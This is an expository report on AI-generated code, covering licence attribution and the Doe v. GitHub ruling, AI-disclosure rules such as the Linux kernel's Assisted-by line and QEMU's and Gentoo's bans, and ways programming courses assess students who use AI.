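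Someone who copies a function from a repository can read its licence there, but someone who gets the same function from a chatbot often doesn't know it has one, and asking the chatbot isn't a reliable way to find out. Xu and Gao's team asked each model for the licence when its answer met the team's definition of a match. GPT-4o's answers were correct for 85 per cent of the permissively licensed functions and for none of the six copyleft ones. Across all 14 models, only 2 of 25 answers about copyleft functions were correct.

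A model that always answered "Apache" would have done about as well as the 85 per cent, because about 84 per cent of the permissively licensed functions in the test set used Apache 2.0. It would also have been wrong about every copyleft function, where a mistake can cost a company most.

### Tools that search for the original

Some coding tools check whether a suggestion matches existing code before showing it to the programmer. According to *It's Weird That it Knows What I Want* (2023), early versions of GitHub Copilot had an optional filter that hid suggestions matching or nearly matching public code on GitHub. GitHub also planned to show links to the matching repositories, which would let a programmer keep the code and credit its author.

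Other tools check code after it has been generated. OpenChain Project's *How big is the risk of using LLM-generated code* (2025) describes work by Oscar Goñi, who used the matching platform SCANOSS to compare models' output with open-source code. *CodeGenLink* (2025) presents a tool that looks for the likely origin and licence of generated code.

Tools that compare text can miss code that a model has rewritten. In Meeus and colleagues' study, text comparison missed 92 per cent of the functions whose behaviour the largest model had memorised. The missed functions may not all be legal problems, since copyright protects how a function is written but not what it does. But a company that cares about its confidential methods would want to know about them.

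Searching for similar behaviour is much harder. The best substitute for running the code was a language model that judged whether two functions did the same thing. It found 68 per cent of the true matches and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other pairs. That works acceptably when the researcher already has the suspected original, but comparing one generated function with a million public ones at the same error rate would produce about 10,000 false matches.

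A search also can't find code that isn't in its database, such as private code that leaked into training data. A match may be a copy whose owner removed the original licence. *It's Weird that it Knows What I Want* suggests using commit dates to find the earliest version, which helps only if the original author published on a site the tool covers.

### Doe v. GitHub

The main American lawsuit over missing credit in generated code began in 2022, when anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. They had published code on GitHub under open-source licences, and their complaint included examples in which Copilot reproduced it almost word for word without names, notices or licence terms. They relied on Section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids intentionally removing or altering copyright management information, such as an author's name or a copyright notice.

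A district court dismissed this claim because it read the law as requiring the output to be identical to the original work, as Sinatra (2024) explains in *How A 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*. On 16 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal. Judge Eric Miller (2026) wrote in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* that the programmers' own allegations showed Copilot creating new works that never contained the information, so it had not removed anything from a copy of an existing work.

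The distinction matters, even though the programmer gets no credit either way, because Section 1202(b) forbids removing credit but doesn't create a general right to receive it. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomes the ruling as a refusal to stretch a narrow rule. *Doe v. Github* (2026), by the technology industry association CCIA, argues that a broader reading could also have made ordinary users liable for creating or sharing similar material. Both organisations had filed briefs supporting the result.

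The court didn't decide whether training or output infringed the programmers' copyright, because they no longer had a claim that it did. It also declined to consider their argument about the "input" side of the system because they had forfeited it, so other plaintiffs can still raise it. The appeal didn't cover the programmers' two remaining claims, for breach of contract. CCIA therefore goes too far when it credits the court, in its headline, with saving AI training. CCIA itself acknowledges that generated code can still lead to liability, and that close similarity can be circumstantial evidence that somebody removed an author's details.

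The ruling gives little protection to a person who submits generated code. It concerned the companies behind Copilot, binds federal courts only in the western United States, and doesn't cancel any licence's conditions. A student or contributor who deletes a stranger's name from a comment in a chatbot's answer would also find it harder to argue that nobody removed anything.

### Copyright in generated code

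New code that a model writes may have no owner under American copyright law, which requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed that requirement in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about an image with a machine named as its only author. The US Copyright Office said the same year that prompts alone generally don't give a user enough control to count as the author, although a person can claim the parts they wrote, changed or arranged creatively.

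Competitors might therefore be free to copy a software company's generated code if nobody substantially edited it. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that businesses are responding by documenting their engineers' contributions, keeping people involved in valuable projects and relying more on trade secrets. The records that coding agents keep could help document those contributions, but a record showing that the agent wrote nearly everything would weaken a company's copyright claim.

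A copyleft licence such as the GPL works because the author owns the copyright and can set conditions on copying. If nobody owns a generated function, an open-source contributor may be unable to enforce the GPL on it. Even then, the function isn't necessarily safe to use, because it may repeat code that somebody else owns.

### Legal duties and honesty

Copyright probably doesn't cover a one-line sort, so a student who hands one in probably has no licence to follow, but she has still misled the teacher if the exercise was to write it herself. A contributor may honestly tell a maintainer that Copilot wrote a function, but if Copilot reproduced it from licensed code, the project may still lack the notice that the licence requires.

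In American law, a person can infringe copyright without knowing it, although their ignorance may reduce what they have to pay, but a fair judgement about honesty depends on what the person knew. A student who uses a chatbot against the rules is responsible for that, but it would be unfair to accuse her of stealing from a programmer she has never heard of. Teachers should keep this in mind when a tool such as MOSS finds the same passage in two students' homework, because two chatbots may have repeated the same public function.

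People who publish generated code in a product, portfolio or shared project have more reason to look for its source. Kernel contributors, for example, have to sign a statement about a patch's origin. Searching for every short function would waste time because most matches would be coincidences. It makes more sense to search for long functions with unusual comments, messages or fixed values, and to replace any that belong to someone whose terms the project can't meet.

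## Disclosure rules in software projects

Linux kernel contributors have to sign a statement about where a patch (a proposed change to the code) came from, because maintainers can't check that themselves. Now that a model can write the whole patch, several projects have changed their rules. Some refuse generated code, while others accept it but ask contributors to disclose it.

### Why maintainers care who wrote a patch

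QEMU is a program that imitates one kind of computer on another. In *docs/devel*, a proposal for QEMU, Bonzini (2026) points out that AI makes a patch easier to write but no easier to understand. AI may even slow review, because the reviewer can't assume that the submitter has thought about every line.

Some programmers think it doesn't matter who or what wrote a patch. In the comments under Corbet's *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (2025), an article on the Linux news site LWN, one reader pointed out that nobody discloses which editor they used, and argued that all that matters is whether the patch is correct. Another replied that reviewers have learnt to look for the mistakes that well-meaning people make. A person is unlikely to write a neat, well-documented patch that relies on functions that don't exist, but a model might. The second reader has the better argument,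 because reviewers can't check everything and use what they know about the author to decide where to look.

Somebody also has to deal with bugs in the code. In *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development*, Corbet (2025) quotes the kernel developer Al Viro, who wants "somebody able to handle active questioning" behind every patch. Another developer, David Hildenbrand, worried that contributors who couldn't explain their code would pass his questions on to the model that wrote it.

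### The Developer Certificate of Origin

Linux adopted the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) in 2004, after a company called SCO had sued IBM over code it said IBM had copied into the kernel. Contributors who accept the certificate confirm one of these things:

- They wrote at least part of the contribution and have the right to submit it under the project's licence.
- They based it on earlier work and, as far as they know, that work's licence allows them to submit it.
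- They are passing on, unchanged, a contribution that someone else has certified in the same way.

They also agree that the project may keep a public record of the contribution. To accept all this, they end the commit message with a line containing "Signed-off-by", their name and their email address. QEMU's *Code provenance* requires this line in every commit. In the kernel, maintainers who pass a patch along add their own lines below, so the list shows the route it took. The first line also indicates the main author.

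The Developer Certificate of Origin covers only the right to submit code, so people can truthfully sign off a patch they barely understand. Generated code can make that right uncertain, because a model may have repeated somebody's licensed code without its user knowing. Berrangé, in *docs: define policy forbidding use of AI code generators*, a 2025 patch to QEMU's rules, argued that nobody could credibly certify generated code as licensed earlier work or as someone else's certified contribution. People who edited the model's output could still say they wrote part of the patch, but they would also need the right to submit the rest.

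Levin, the developer at the centre of the kernel's dispute, was asked at a conference about the licensing of generated code. He said he hadn't really thought about it and assumed he was free to use whatever a model produced.

### The patch Sasha Levin didn't write

Sasha Levin helps maintain the stable versions of the Linux kernel, which receive fixes after release. At a conference in June 2025, he revealed that an AI model had written an entire patch credited to him, including its description. He had reviewed and tested the patch, and it was already part of Linux 6.15.

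The patch moved a hash table, a structure for fast lookups, to a different set of kernel functions. These functions take the table's size as an exponent of two, so the model correctly changed 128 to 7. It also removed a step that was no longer necessary.

Steven Rostedt, the maintainer who had accepted the patch, found out from the LWN article. In *ReviewGPT*, a comment under that article, he wrote as nevets (2025) that he had missed one of the changes. The model had deleted a label, "__read_mostly", which marks data that the kernel often reads but rarely changes. Rostedt first thought the deletion was a bug, then decided it was probably harmless because speed didn't matter much in that part of the kernel. He still thought it should have been a separate patch. He had missed it because he thought Levin had written the code, and he didn't expect Levin to remove the label without mentioning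 it.

Rostedt reasonably trusted Levin and saved time by relying on what he knew of how Levin worked, but that knowledge didn't apply to the model. Levin's own review didn't make up for this, since the deletion got through without an explanation. In the discussion of Gilbert's proposal a month later, Rostedt said that if he had known about the model, he would have examined the patch more thoroughly and found what he called a very minor mistake.

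No written rule required Levin to mention the model. Whether he passed off generated code as his own therefore depends on what maintainers could expect, and kernel developers didn't agree on that. Kees Cook described a "kind of an unwritten rule" that people give details of any complex tools they use. But Levin compared models to compilers, which nobody mentions. He also told a public audience about the patch himself, which makes it hard to believe he meant to deceive anyone.

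### The debate in 2025

Gilbert proposed a "Generated-by" line for commit messages in July 2025. He hoped it would prompt people to admit using AI and check its output. He also hoped it would let the project trace code if a copyright problem came up or a tool turned out to make a particular kind of mistake. The line would also help projects that ban generated code but borrow code from the kernel.

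Levin (2025), in *Add AI coding assistant configuration to Linux kernel*, suggested using the existing co-developer label instead. In his example patch, Claude had corrected "dont" to "don't" and was named as co-developer. Kernel rules normally require a co-developer to sign off too, and Cook objected that a model has no legal standing to do so. Hildenbrand and Konstantin Ryabitsev preferred a new label, "Assisted-by".

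The developers also disagreed about where disclosure should start. Levin asked whether a programmer would have to credit a checking tool for writing code if it found a clumsy line and suggested a replacement, and whether it would matter if the tool made the change itself. Rostedt proposed treating AI like another developer and crediting it whenever a person would deserve credit for the same help, a rule much like Martin's test for spellcheckers.

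Few of them seem to have expected a ban to work. Cook called one "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable". Mark Brown expected some people to use the tools without saying so, whatever the rules were, and thought it better to encourage them to be open about it.

Some developers were already disclosing their use of AI without knowing whether they had to. In November, Layton (2025) told reviewers in *LLM disclosure* that Claude Code had produced the first version of a patch and that he had fixed several things it missed. He wasn't sure how to credit it, or whether he needed to. His colleague Neil Brown thought he didn't need to, as long as Layton understood the change and could defend it as well as if he had written it himself.

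Members of the Linux kernel's Technical Advisory Board drafted AI guidelines for developers that month, according to heise online's *Linux: AI Guidelines for Kernel Developers Under Discussion* (2025). Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wanted the project to treat AI as an ordinary tool.

### The rule in Linux 7.0

Under the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* policy, an AI agent must not add a Signed-off-by line, because only a person can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person who submits the patch must review all the generated code, make sure it meets the licensing requirements, add their own Signed-off-by line and take full responsibility for the code. It's FOSS reported in *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* that the policy came out with Linux 7.0 in 2026.

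Contributions "should" also include an Assisted-by line that names the AI tool, the model version and any specialised analysis tools. Ordinary tools such as editors and compilers don't belong there. If a volunteer had used Claude to write the function that sorts records by date, the commit message might look like this invented example:

```
records: sort entries by date

The viewer prints entries in the order they arrive, so an old entry can appear above a new one. Sorting them by date before printing, with undated entries last, would fix this.

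Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus sparse
Signed-off-by: Ada Example <her email address>
Signed-off-by: Max Maintainer <his email address>
```

"Sparse" is an older program that checks kernel code for errors. Ada's sign-off covers every line of the patch, including the ones Claude wrote. Max is the maintainer who accepted the patch.

### Why the kernel dropped the model's name

In the later version of the Linux kernel document, Ada's line would read "Assisted-by: LLM sparse". Brauner (2026) proposed this shorter form on 1 July in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, complaining that the project's history had become free advertising for AI companies. He couldn't see a use for the names of the AI tools. He would have preferred to drop disclosure altogether, but offered the shorter line as a compromise so that reviewers would still know to take care.

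Jonathan Corbet, who edits LWN and maintains the kernel's documentation, answered with the reasons he remembered. If a court ruled against a particular model, or if a model tended to introduce a certain kind of security flaw, the project could find the commits that might be affected. Corbet (2026) wouldn't predict whether either use would prove worthwhile.

The next day Layton, who had volunteered his own use of Claude eight months earlier, proposed removing the attribution requirement. He argued that not everyone followed it, that it advertised proprietary products, and that nobody had explained why the project wanted the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, replied that he needed the information to decide how to review a patch (Greg KH, 2026). He didn't care which model was used, and told people to make up a name if they liked.

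Dropping the names also made practical sense because some developers use unreleased models whose names may not be public, as Theodore Tso pointed out in a message quoted by Carvalho Chehab (2026).

On 22 July, Corbet (2026) posted *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, a tidied version of Brauner's patch, and asked whether there was a consensus for it. He also asked whether the change would satisfy at least one maintainer who had been deleting Assisted-by lines before accepting patches. Reviewers would have seen the line before the maintainer deleted it, but anyone who later searched the project's history for generated code would miss that commit.

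The new line is good enough for Kroah-Hartman's purpose, but the project can no longer use it to find every commit that a particular model helped with. That seems a modest loss, because contributors didn't always name the model, and after a court ruling the project could still start from all the commits marked as AI-assisted.

More surprisingly, the new format has no place to say how the contributor used AI. One participant on the Linux kernel mailing list thought most people in the discussion considered this the most important information. Ryabitsev had shown that he could easily get an agent to add a note such as "design, codegen, tests". A reviewer would check a patch very differently if a model had designed it than if a model had only written the tests. The kernel's separate guidelines on generated content do call for disclosure of which parts a tool produced, but contributors have to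 explain that in their own words.

Under the later document, AI assistants should also try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, write and test a fix, and state plainly what they couldn't test. They must never send anything themselves. A test that reproduces the bug helps maintainers in a way a label can't, because it is useful whoever wrote it.

### Projects that refuse generated code

Gentoo, a version of Linux, has one of the strictest rules. In April 2024 its council voted to forbid any contribution made with the help of AI language tools, citing copyright, ethics and quality. *Project:Council/AI policy* (2024) still allows Gentoo to package outside software whose developers use AI, so Gentoo users may still be running plenty of AI-generated code, including in the kernel.

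NetBSD, another operating system, treats generated code as "tainted" and requires written approval before anyone adds it, according to It's FOSS. The phone operating system postmarketOS banned AI-generated contributions in February 2026. A contributor to Drupal, a website-building system, cited postmarketOS in a discussion about bans and described long, plausible submissions that had wasted hours of people's time.

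In 2025, QEMU banned any contribution that maintainers knew or suspected involved an AI code generator. Berrangé recommended starting with a strict rule and relaxing it later. In May 2026, Bonzini proposed relaxing the ban to allow AI for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. Contributors would have to ask a maintainer before using AI for anything else.

Bonzini chose these because the project could easily remove them if a copyright problem appeared. Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, saw a problem with letting maintainers make exceptions. A maintainer can reasonably volunteer to do extra review, but one maintainer's exception could leave the whole project with code that is hard to remove. Maydell was also uneasy about AI-generated documentation. Documentation is supposed to record what the programmers intended, and a model that derives it from the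 code can only describe what the code does.

| Project and rule | Generated code | What contributors state |
|---|---|---|
| Gentoo, 2024 | Forbidden | Nothing |
| NetBSD | Needs written approval first | Enough to get approval |
| QEMU, 2025 | Refused if known or suspected | Nothing |
| QEMU, proposed May 2026 | Allowed for limited purposes | What they used AI for |
| Linux 7.0 | Allowed | Tool and model |
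| Linux, later version | Allowed | That they used a language model |

QEMU's proposed line, "AI-used-for", would list what a contributor used AI for, such as code, tests or research, but not which product they used. Autocomplete would be exempt. Contributors could include their prompts, but only if these would help a reviewer. Bonzini gives "Write testcases for the new functions" as one example of an unhelpful prompt. A helpful one would specify which field to move from one structure to another, so that a reviewer could compare the instruction with the result. QEMU's proposal is better suited to review than either version of the kernel's line.

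Xen, which runs several operating systems on one machine, followed the Linux kernel instead. In June, Zuschlag (2026) added the Assisted-by line to Xen's documentation, in *docs/process*, as a way contributors "may" disclose AI use.

Debian, another version of Linux, debated the question in February 2026. In *Re: GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026), Arian Ott opposed allowing generated contributions, partly because they might make a system known for its stability less stable. The F-Droid proposal *Interim Policy on Use of Generative AI* later suggested that F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps, use Debian's new policy, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", until it had its own.

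Before Linux 7.0, the kernel project relied on human accountability alone. In 2025, Levin described its policy as accepting generated patches on the same terms as any others. Layton's proposal would have roughly restored that policy, since it deleted the section on attribution but kept the contributor's duty to review the code and take responsibility for it.

### How many contributors disclose

Brauner says that most people other than core developers don't disclose their use of AI. He reviews kernel patches regularly, so his impression is some evidence, but he gives no figure, and nobody can directly count the people who don't disclose. A project can count its Assisted-by lines, but if maintainers have deleted some of them, the count will miss some disclosed use too.

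To calculate its disclosure rate, a project would also need to know how many patches contain generated code. In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the amount of such code in eight projects, including Kafka and pandas, between 2021 and 2025. They had no code of known origin from these projects, so they used a detector at its default threshold. The share of code the detector flagged fell over that period.

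Programmers are very unlikely to have used AI less and less during that time. Ji and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 developers in which 90 per cent used AI at work. More plausibly, the detector became worse at recognising generated code as models changed, or had been flagging human code from the start. The results, which the researchers stress are only a proxy, can't provide the missing number. Neither can the survey, because someone who uses AI at work may not use it for every patch.

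A project could get a better estimate by picking recent patches at random, asking the contributors in confidence how they wrote them, and comparing the answers with the labels. Some contributors would still lie, but they would have less reason to if their answers couldn't affect the patch.

### What disclosure costs a contributor

Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, told the mailing list that AI disclosures help him decide how to review a patch and what priority to give it. If disclosure lowers a patch's priority, contributors who disclose may wait longer than those who don't. Kroah-Hartman also reviews patches with AI disclosures differently. Neither said he rejects them more often.

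Extra scrutiny would have improved Levin's patch and done him little harm, so it isn't necessarily a penalty. But a contributor whose patch waits for weeks because they disclosed using AI has a good reason not to disclose it next time. The hiring experiments with cover letters also suggest that disclosure can affect how people judge the work.

A fair test of whether reviewers are harsher on patches labelled as AI-generated would give them the same patches with and without the label. Comparing acceptance rates for existing patches wouldn't be enough, because the labelled ones might be worse or, if Brauner is right about who discloses, might come from more experienced people. The reviewers would have to agree to take part, because the kernel's developers once banned a whole university after its researchers sent them deliberately faulty patches.

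### Whether an unenforceable rule is worth having

Opponents of disclosure argue that only honest people will comply. If Brauner is right, the problem is worse, because the label mostly appears on patches from core developers, whom maintainers already trust, and seldom on patches from strangers.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patches contain generated code and that half of those 300 are labelled. Of the 850 unlabelled patches, 150 contain generated code. That is about 18 per cent, compared with 30 per cent of all patches, so maintainers can't assume that an unlabelled patch is free of generated code. If nine in ten of the 300 were labelled, the figure would be about 4 per cent.

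In Corbet's (2026) experience, many people who don't disclose AI use don't know the rule. When he asked documentation contributors where their work had come from, they tended to admit using AI, apologise and add the label from then on. This is one maintainer's recollection, and it can't include anyone who lied to him successfully. Still, it suggests that much nondisclosure is unintentional and that asking contributors reduces it. Agents can also add the label automatically.

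A disclosure rule can't stop someone determined to hide their use of AI, and detectors don't help, because they miss most of the generated code in files that also contain human work. But a ban is just as hard to enforce, and people who have already used AI must either hide it or discard the patch. A ban makes more sense for a project that wants fewer patches, or one that considers the legal risk of generated code unacceptable even when contributors disclose it.

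A disclosure rule makes it easier to hold contributors accountable. Before the rule existed, Levin could reasonably think he had nothing to declare. Now a maintainer can cite the rule and ask about AI use, and a contributor who answers falsely has clearly done something wrong. Kroah-Hartman says that if people lie, "that's on them".

The Linux kernel's wording is that contributors "should" add a disclosure label, which is weaker than a requirement. A counter-proposal on the kernel mailing list would have changed "should" to "must" for patches with significant generated portions. That rule would be clearer and would exclude trivial uses that few reviewers care about.

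The threat of exposure also works much better on contributors like Levin and Layton, who would lose the trust of colleagues they have worked with for years, than on a stranger who sends a single patch and has little to lose. Maintainers can ask strangers technical questions, but over email a model may write the answers too.

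## How courses can assess students who have access to AI

Teachers can watch students work in a room without a chatbot, but programming teachers disagree about what to test. Some want students to write code unaided. Others would rather give students a model and test whether they can design a program, specify it and review the model's work.

### Whether students should still code unaided

The argument for having students code unaided is that people who can't program can't tell when a model has made a mistake. Someone who has never made the mistake of comparing dates as text, which puts 10 March before 9 March, may not think to test a generated sorting function for it. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an online workshop in July 2026 where about 70 computing teachers discussed the question. One teacher observed that experts who say they no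 longer write code still step in to make specific decisions, such as which of two libraries to use. They can do that only because they know how both libraries work. Another participant said that a model may correctly guess what a vague request means, but a person who can't read the program can't check the guess.

Teachers on the other side reply that models already make many of these decisions well. Within minutes, a model can try both libraries, time them, write the tests and choose a library. One participant had designed a course on reading code because she expected students to read far more of it than they wrote. Six months later she spent a week having one model write code and another review it, with nobody reading any of it, and she no longer believed students would need to know how to read code. NUS-Google Workshops' *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative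 AI Era* (2026), a white paper based on two meetings in Singapore, recommends more teaching of system design, abstraction and verification. If graduates will mostly need those skills, an exam that asks students to write loops from memory tests the wrong thing.

Both sides want graduates who can catch a model's mistakes, so much of the dispute is about whether writing code is the best way to learn how. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning beginners to a course built on unaided coding or to one built on specifying and reviewing generated code, with equal hours. At the end, everyone would get an AI assistant and an unfamiliar program with planted faults, some of which the assistant misses. If the unaided coding group found clearly more faults, that would justify keeping unaided coding in the course. The researchers could also check whether marks in an unaided coding exam predict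 who finds the faults, and so whether such an exam is worth setting.

The evidence so far is mixed. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* cites an introductory course that built AI tools into the teaching, and its students were as good at tracing and explaining code as students on a traditional course. But in Shen and Tamkin's study, people who used AI did worse at debugging, a skill that reviewers need.

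For now, requiring some unaided coding early on is the safer choice. Today's teachers learnt to program before they learnt to use AI, as Akbar and colleagues point out, so they have no experience of learning the other way round. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) describes one teacher who relaxes the rules as students advance. The teacher bans AI for beginners, lets data structures students use Copilot for projects but gives them pen-and-paper exams, and requires students on the AI course to use AI.

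### What teachers had changed by October 2025

The largest survey of these changes comes from a task force of the ACM, a professional body for computing. In *ACM Task Force on Generative AI and Programming Assessment Final Report*, Gordon, Denny and colleagues describe 763 responses collected between May and October 2025. About 250 respondents answered at most one question, so most results are based on 500 answers or fewer.

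Of the 712 teachers who answered a question about policies on students' use of AI, 45 per cent said their institution or department had one, 39 per cent said it didn't, and 16 per cent weren't sure. Several may work at the same university, so these aren't shares of institutions. The policies they described generally require students to disclose any use of AI, and treat undisclosed or unauthorised use as plagiarism. Some allow any use that the student reports, while others ban AI in first programming courses or cap it at 20 or 25 per cent of the work. A cap like that is hard to apply to code, because ten generated lines in a 100-line program may contain the whole algorithm.

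Some 68 per cent of 459 teachers had changed how they assessed students, and 276 of them described the changes.

| Change | Teachers who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| More in-person or proctored exams | 56 |
| Less weight on take-home work | 38 |
| Oral exams, interviews or presentations | 36 |
| Exams or assignments on paper | 35 |
| Projects that AI can't easily complete | 34 |
| Technical restrictions, such as locked-down browsers | 26 |
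| Checking work for AI use, by eye or with software | 17 |
| Required disclosure of AI use | 16 |
| Assignments that allow or require AI | 16 |

Gordon and colleagues had Claude sort the answers into themes, then removed the wrong matches by hand. They don't mention searching for answers that Claude had missed, so the counts may be too low. Teachers also chose whether to respond, and those who had changed something may have been keener to do so.

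### Proctored exams

In a proctored computer exam, students write and run programs on machines that block chatbots and the web. One of the workshop's participants has students bring laptops and type their answers under supervision, so that software can do much of the marking. Staff then spend most of their time setting questions and supervising, and their workload grows slowly with class size. Paper exams need no special equipment, but one teacher in the ACM survey called writing code on paper just to keep AI out "complete nonsense". Workshop participants found paper exams painful to mark, and students can't run their code to find errors.

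*To Police or to Guide* (2026), a study of computing instructors' AI policies, reports that paper exams restored instructors' confidence in the marks they gave. They have reason to be confident about who did the work, but there is little measured evidence on how moving to proctored exams affects learning. One workshop participant runs four 50-minute exams in a testing centre, where students choose their time slots. Scores fell five points from one semester to the next, and the teacher suspects that students had started using AI to do the assignments. This is one person's account of two classes, but it resembles the gap between homework and exam results at Purdue.

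The main weakness of these exams is that fifty minutes is too short to test how someone designs a large program or works in a team. Remote students are also hard to supervise. Participants said that remote proctoring companies now record sessions and use software to flag suspicious moments for people to review, which has increased the amount of reviewing. Privacy law prohibits such recordings in some places.

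### Making homework count for less

Suppose a student generates all the homework with AI, gets full marks for it and scores 40 per cent in the exam. The student's final grade is 64 per cent if homework counts for 40 per cent of it and the exam for the rest, but 46 per cent if homework counts for only 10 per cent. Reducing the weight of homework takes no staff time and makes the final grade depend mostly on supervised work.

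It may do little for learning, though. Generating the homework still saves the student an evening, and an honest student now gets less credit for doing it. On one systems programming course with 700 students, more people failed the in-person tests after the teacher introduced an open-ended project. Akbar and colleagues quote the teacher, who thought these students had "deluded themselves into thinking they were learning when they weren't", rather than cheated on the project. A short supervised test in the first few weeks would let such students find out in time to do something about it.

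### Code defences

In a code defence, students explain or change the code they submitted. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* describes a course that Utah State University built around code defences in autumn 2025. Each week, the 96 students had to discuss their code for 15 minutes with one of 11 trained teaching assistants. The interview counted for 70 per cent of the assignment mark and the code for 30.

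Assistants followed a script with a marking scale for each part. They first kept the code hidden and asked the student to summarise the problem and describe the solution in plain English. Then they opened the program, asked the student to match each part of the plan to the code, and ran some test cases.

The students sat the same two proctored exams as the classes of 2023 and 2024, and none of the differences in average marks was statistically significant. A drop in average marks of more than about 3 percentage points is unlikely, which is reassuring for a course that had just lifted its ban on AI. But the exams were mostly multiple choice, so they didn't show whether students could write a program alone. Students spent about as long on their assignments as the 2024 class had, and 90 per cent said the interviews motivated them to understand their code.

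The students' main complaint was inconsistent examiners. Of 92 students who said what they disliked, 31 mentioned assistants who marked more harshly or asked harder questions than others, and 13 mentioned interviews that overran, one of which lasted about 80 minutes. Students who missed an interview originally got zero for the whole assignment, but they can now keep the marks for the code.

A student can also pass by studying generated code carefully, without being able to write anything like it. One teacher at a workshop had a student who had clearly used AI but could answer every question. The teacher felt the mark should be lower but couldn't say why. The other teachers thought the student had earned the mark if the course allowed AI, and that otherwise any penalty should be for breaking the rule, not for the answers. A teacher who wants to know whether students can write code should ask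 them to change the program on the spot, for example to move records without a date to the end of a list.

### Staffing oral checks for 500 students

Ten minutes each for 500 students comes to about 83 hours of questioning. Checking a random fifth of them takes about 17 hours.

Oral exams take more staff time than the questioning alone. In *Explain Your Code*, Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026) cite a course where 21 staff gave 628 students two five-minute oral exams each. The questioning would have taken about 105 hours, but the exams took about 180 hours of staff time. At that ratio, examining the 500 students would take about 143 hours, and examining a random fifth of them would take about 29.

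Rooms for oral assessments can be as hard to find as examiners. HERDSA's *Interactive orals at scale*, an account from Australia, describes ten-minute conversations with 230 students about lesson plans. The conversations took only 38 hours in total, but staff had to book quiet rooms for three weeks. The University of Sydney held more than 400 such conversations over seven days in one large room with three or four stations. The university's *What we learned from 400+ Interactive Oral Assessments in STEM* argues that the time is comparable to marking reports, since a 3,000-word report takes at least 15 minutes to mark. This argument works for courses that mark by hand, but a programming course that marks homework automatically would not save those hours by switching to oral assessments.

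Examining students in groups takes less time. The University of Melbourne's *From code to conversation* describes 20-minute sessions for groups of three or four, in which every student answers at least one question about their own code. Examining 500 students in groups of four would take about 42 hours, though each student would get only about five minutes.

If a course checks a fifth of the class on each of five assignments, drawing at random from the whole class each time, about a third of students will never be checked. It would be fairer to examine everyone once over the five assignments, in an unpredictable order, and to re-examine a few so that students know they could be checked again.

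One short oral exam is also a poor basis for a large share of the grade. In the course with 628 students, the correlation between students' two scores was only 0.34. It may be low partly because students understood one topic better than another. If the differences between the two scores were all noise, the average of five such exams would have a correlation of about 0.72 with the average of another five. Weekly interviews that each count for little are therefore safer than a single interview that decides the grade.

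### An AI examiner

Sarne and colleagues tried to avoid the staffing problem by having a model ask the questions. In spring 2026 their system examined 247 students at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, on an operating systems course that allowed them to use AI for the exercises. Each student sat at a locked-down computer in a room with cameras but no supervisor, and had 16 minutes to type answers to three questions about specific lines of their code. A good answer led to a harder question, and a poor answer led to an easier one.

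A second AI agent marked the transcript without direct access to the code, and a third marked the code without seeing the transcript:

final grade = 0.75 × examination score + 0.25 × code quality score

On the second exercise, nearly all students' programs passed the automatic tests, but examination scores ranged from 15 to 93. On the third, examination scores had a correlation of 0.42 with students' average grades in their other courses, while code quality scores had almost no correlation with those grades. The examination questions therefore revealed differences between students that were not apparent from their programs.

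No human examiner marked the same students, so it isn't clear how much of the score reflects understanding. Students who wrote longer answers got higher scores, and controlling for length reduced the correlation between scores and other grades to 0.35. The correlation between students' scores on two exercises was 0.31, about as low as with human examiners.

Model fees came to at most $1.37 per examination. A teaching assistant spent about 80 hours building the system and 40 running it, and staff spent two or three hours per exercise checking the question topics. People would have needed about 146 hours just to ask the questions.

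The system's code reviewer also wrongly deducted marks from 148 of 216 students for a fault in a file that staff had supplied with the third exercise. The course restored the marks for all of them, including those who hadn't appealed. Five students appealed against their examination scores, and staff upheld all five appeals. Nobody systematically re-marked the other students' answers, so there may have been more errors.

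### Short quizzes on submitted code

Instructors can put many of the same questions in a written quiz, which doesn't need an interviewer. In *Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era*, Chung (2026) describes allowing AI on homework in an advanced course at Lawrence Technological University in Michigan. Most assignments counted for 2 per cent of the grade instead of 5, and after the deadline students took a closed-book quiz worth 5 per cent per assignment. They had to outline their algorithm, fill in missing lines, explain a passage of code or work out what a program would print.

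Chung found almost no correlation between the share of code that students said AI had generated and their quiz or course marks, and concludes that the quizzes reduced the risk of students leaving the thinking to AI. The data can't support that conclusion, because the class had only 14 students, there was no comparison class without quizzes, and students reported their own AI use. With so few students, the correlation of 0.105 between AI use and total marks is compatible with anything from about −0.45 to 0.60. Most students liked the arrangement, and 13 of the 14 said the quizzes motivated them to read and understand the code.

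Chung says the only disadvantage is the extra work for the instructor. If each script took four minutes to mark, marking one quiz for a class of 500 would take about 33 hours. Software can reduce this work. Sarne and colleagues describe an earlier system that generates multiple-choice questions from each student's own program, using its line numbers and variable names. However, the instructor can't follow up on a vague answer in a quiz, and a student who has memorised an explanation has a better chance of passing a quiz than an interview.

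### Assignments that allow AI if students declare it

Chung's students had to declare at the top of every file what percentage of the code AI had generated, how they had used AI, whether they understood every part of the code and whether they could modify it alone. Few students are likely to say that they don't fully understand code they are submitting for marks, or that they couldn't modify it alone.

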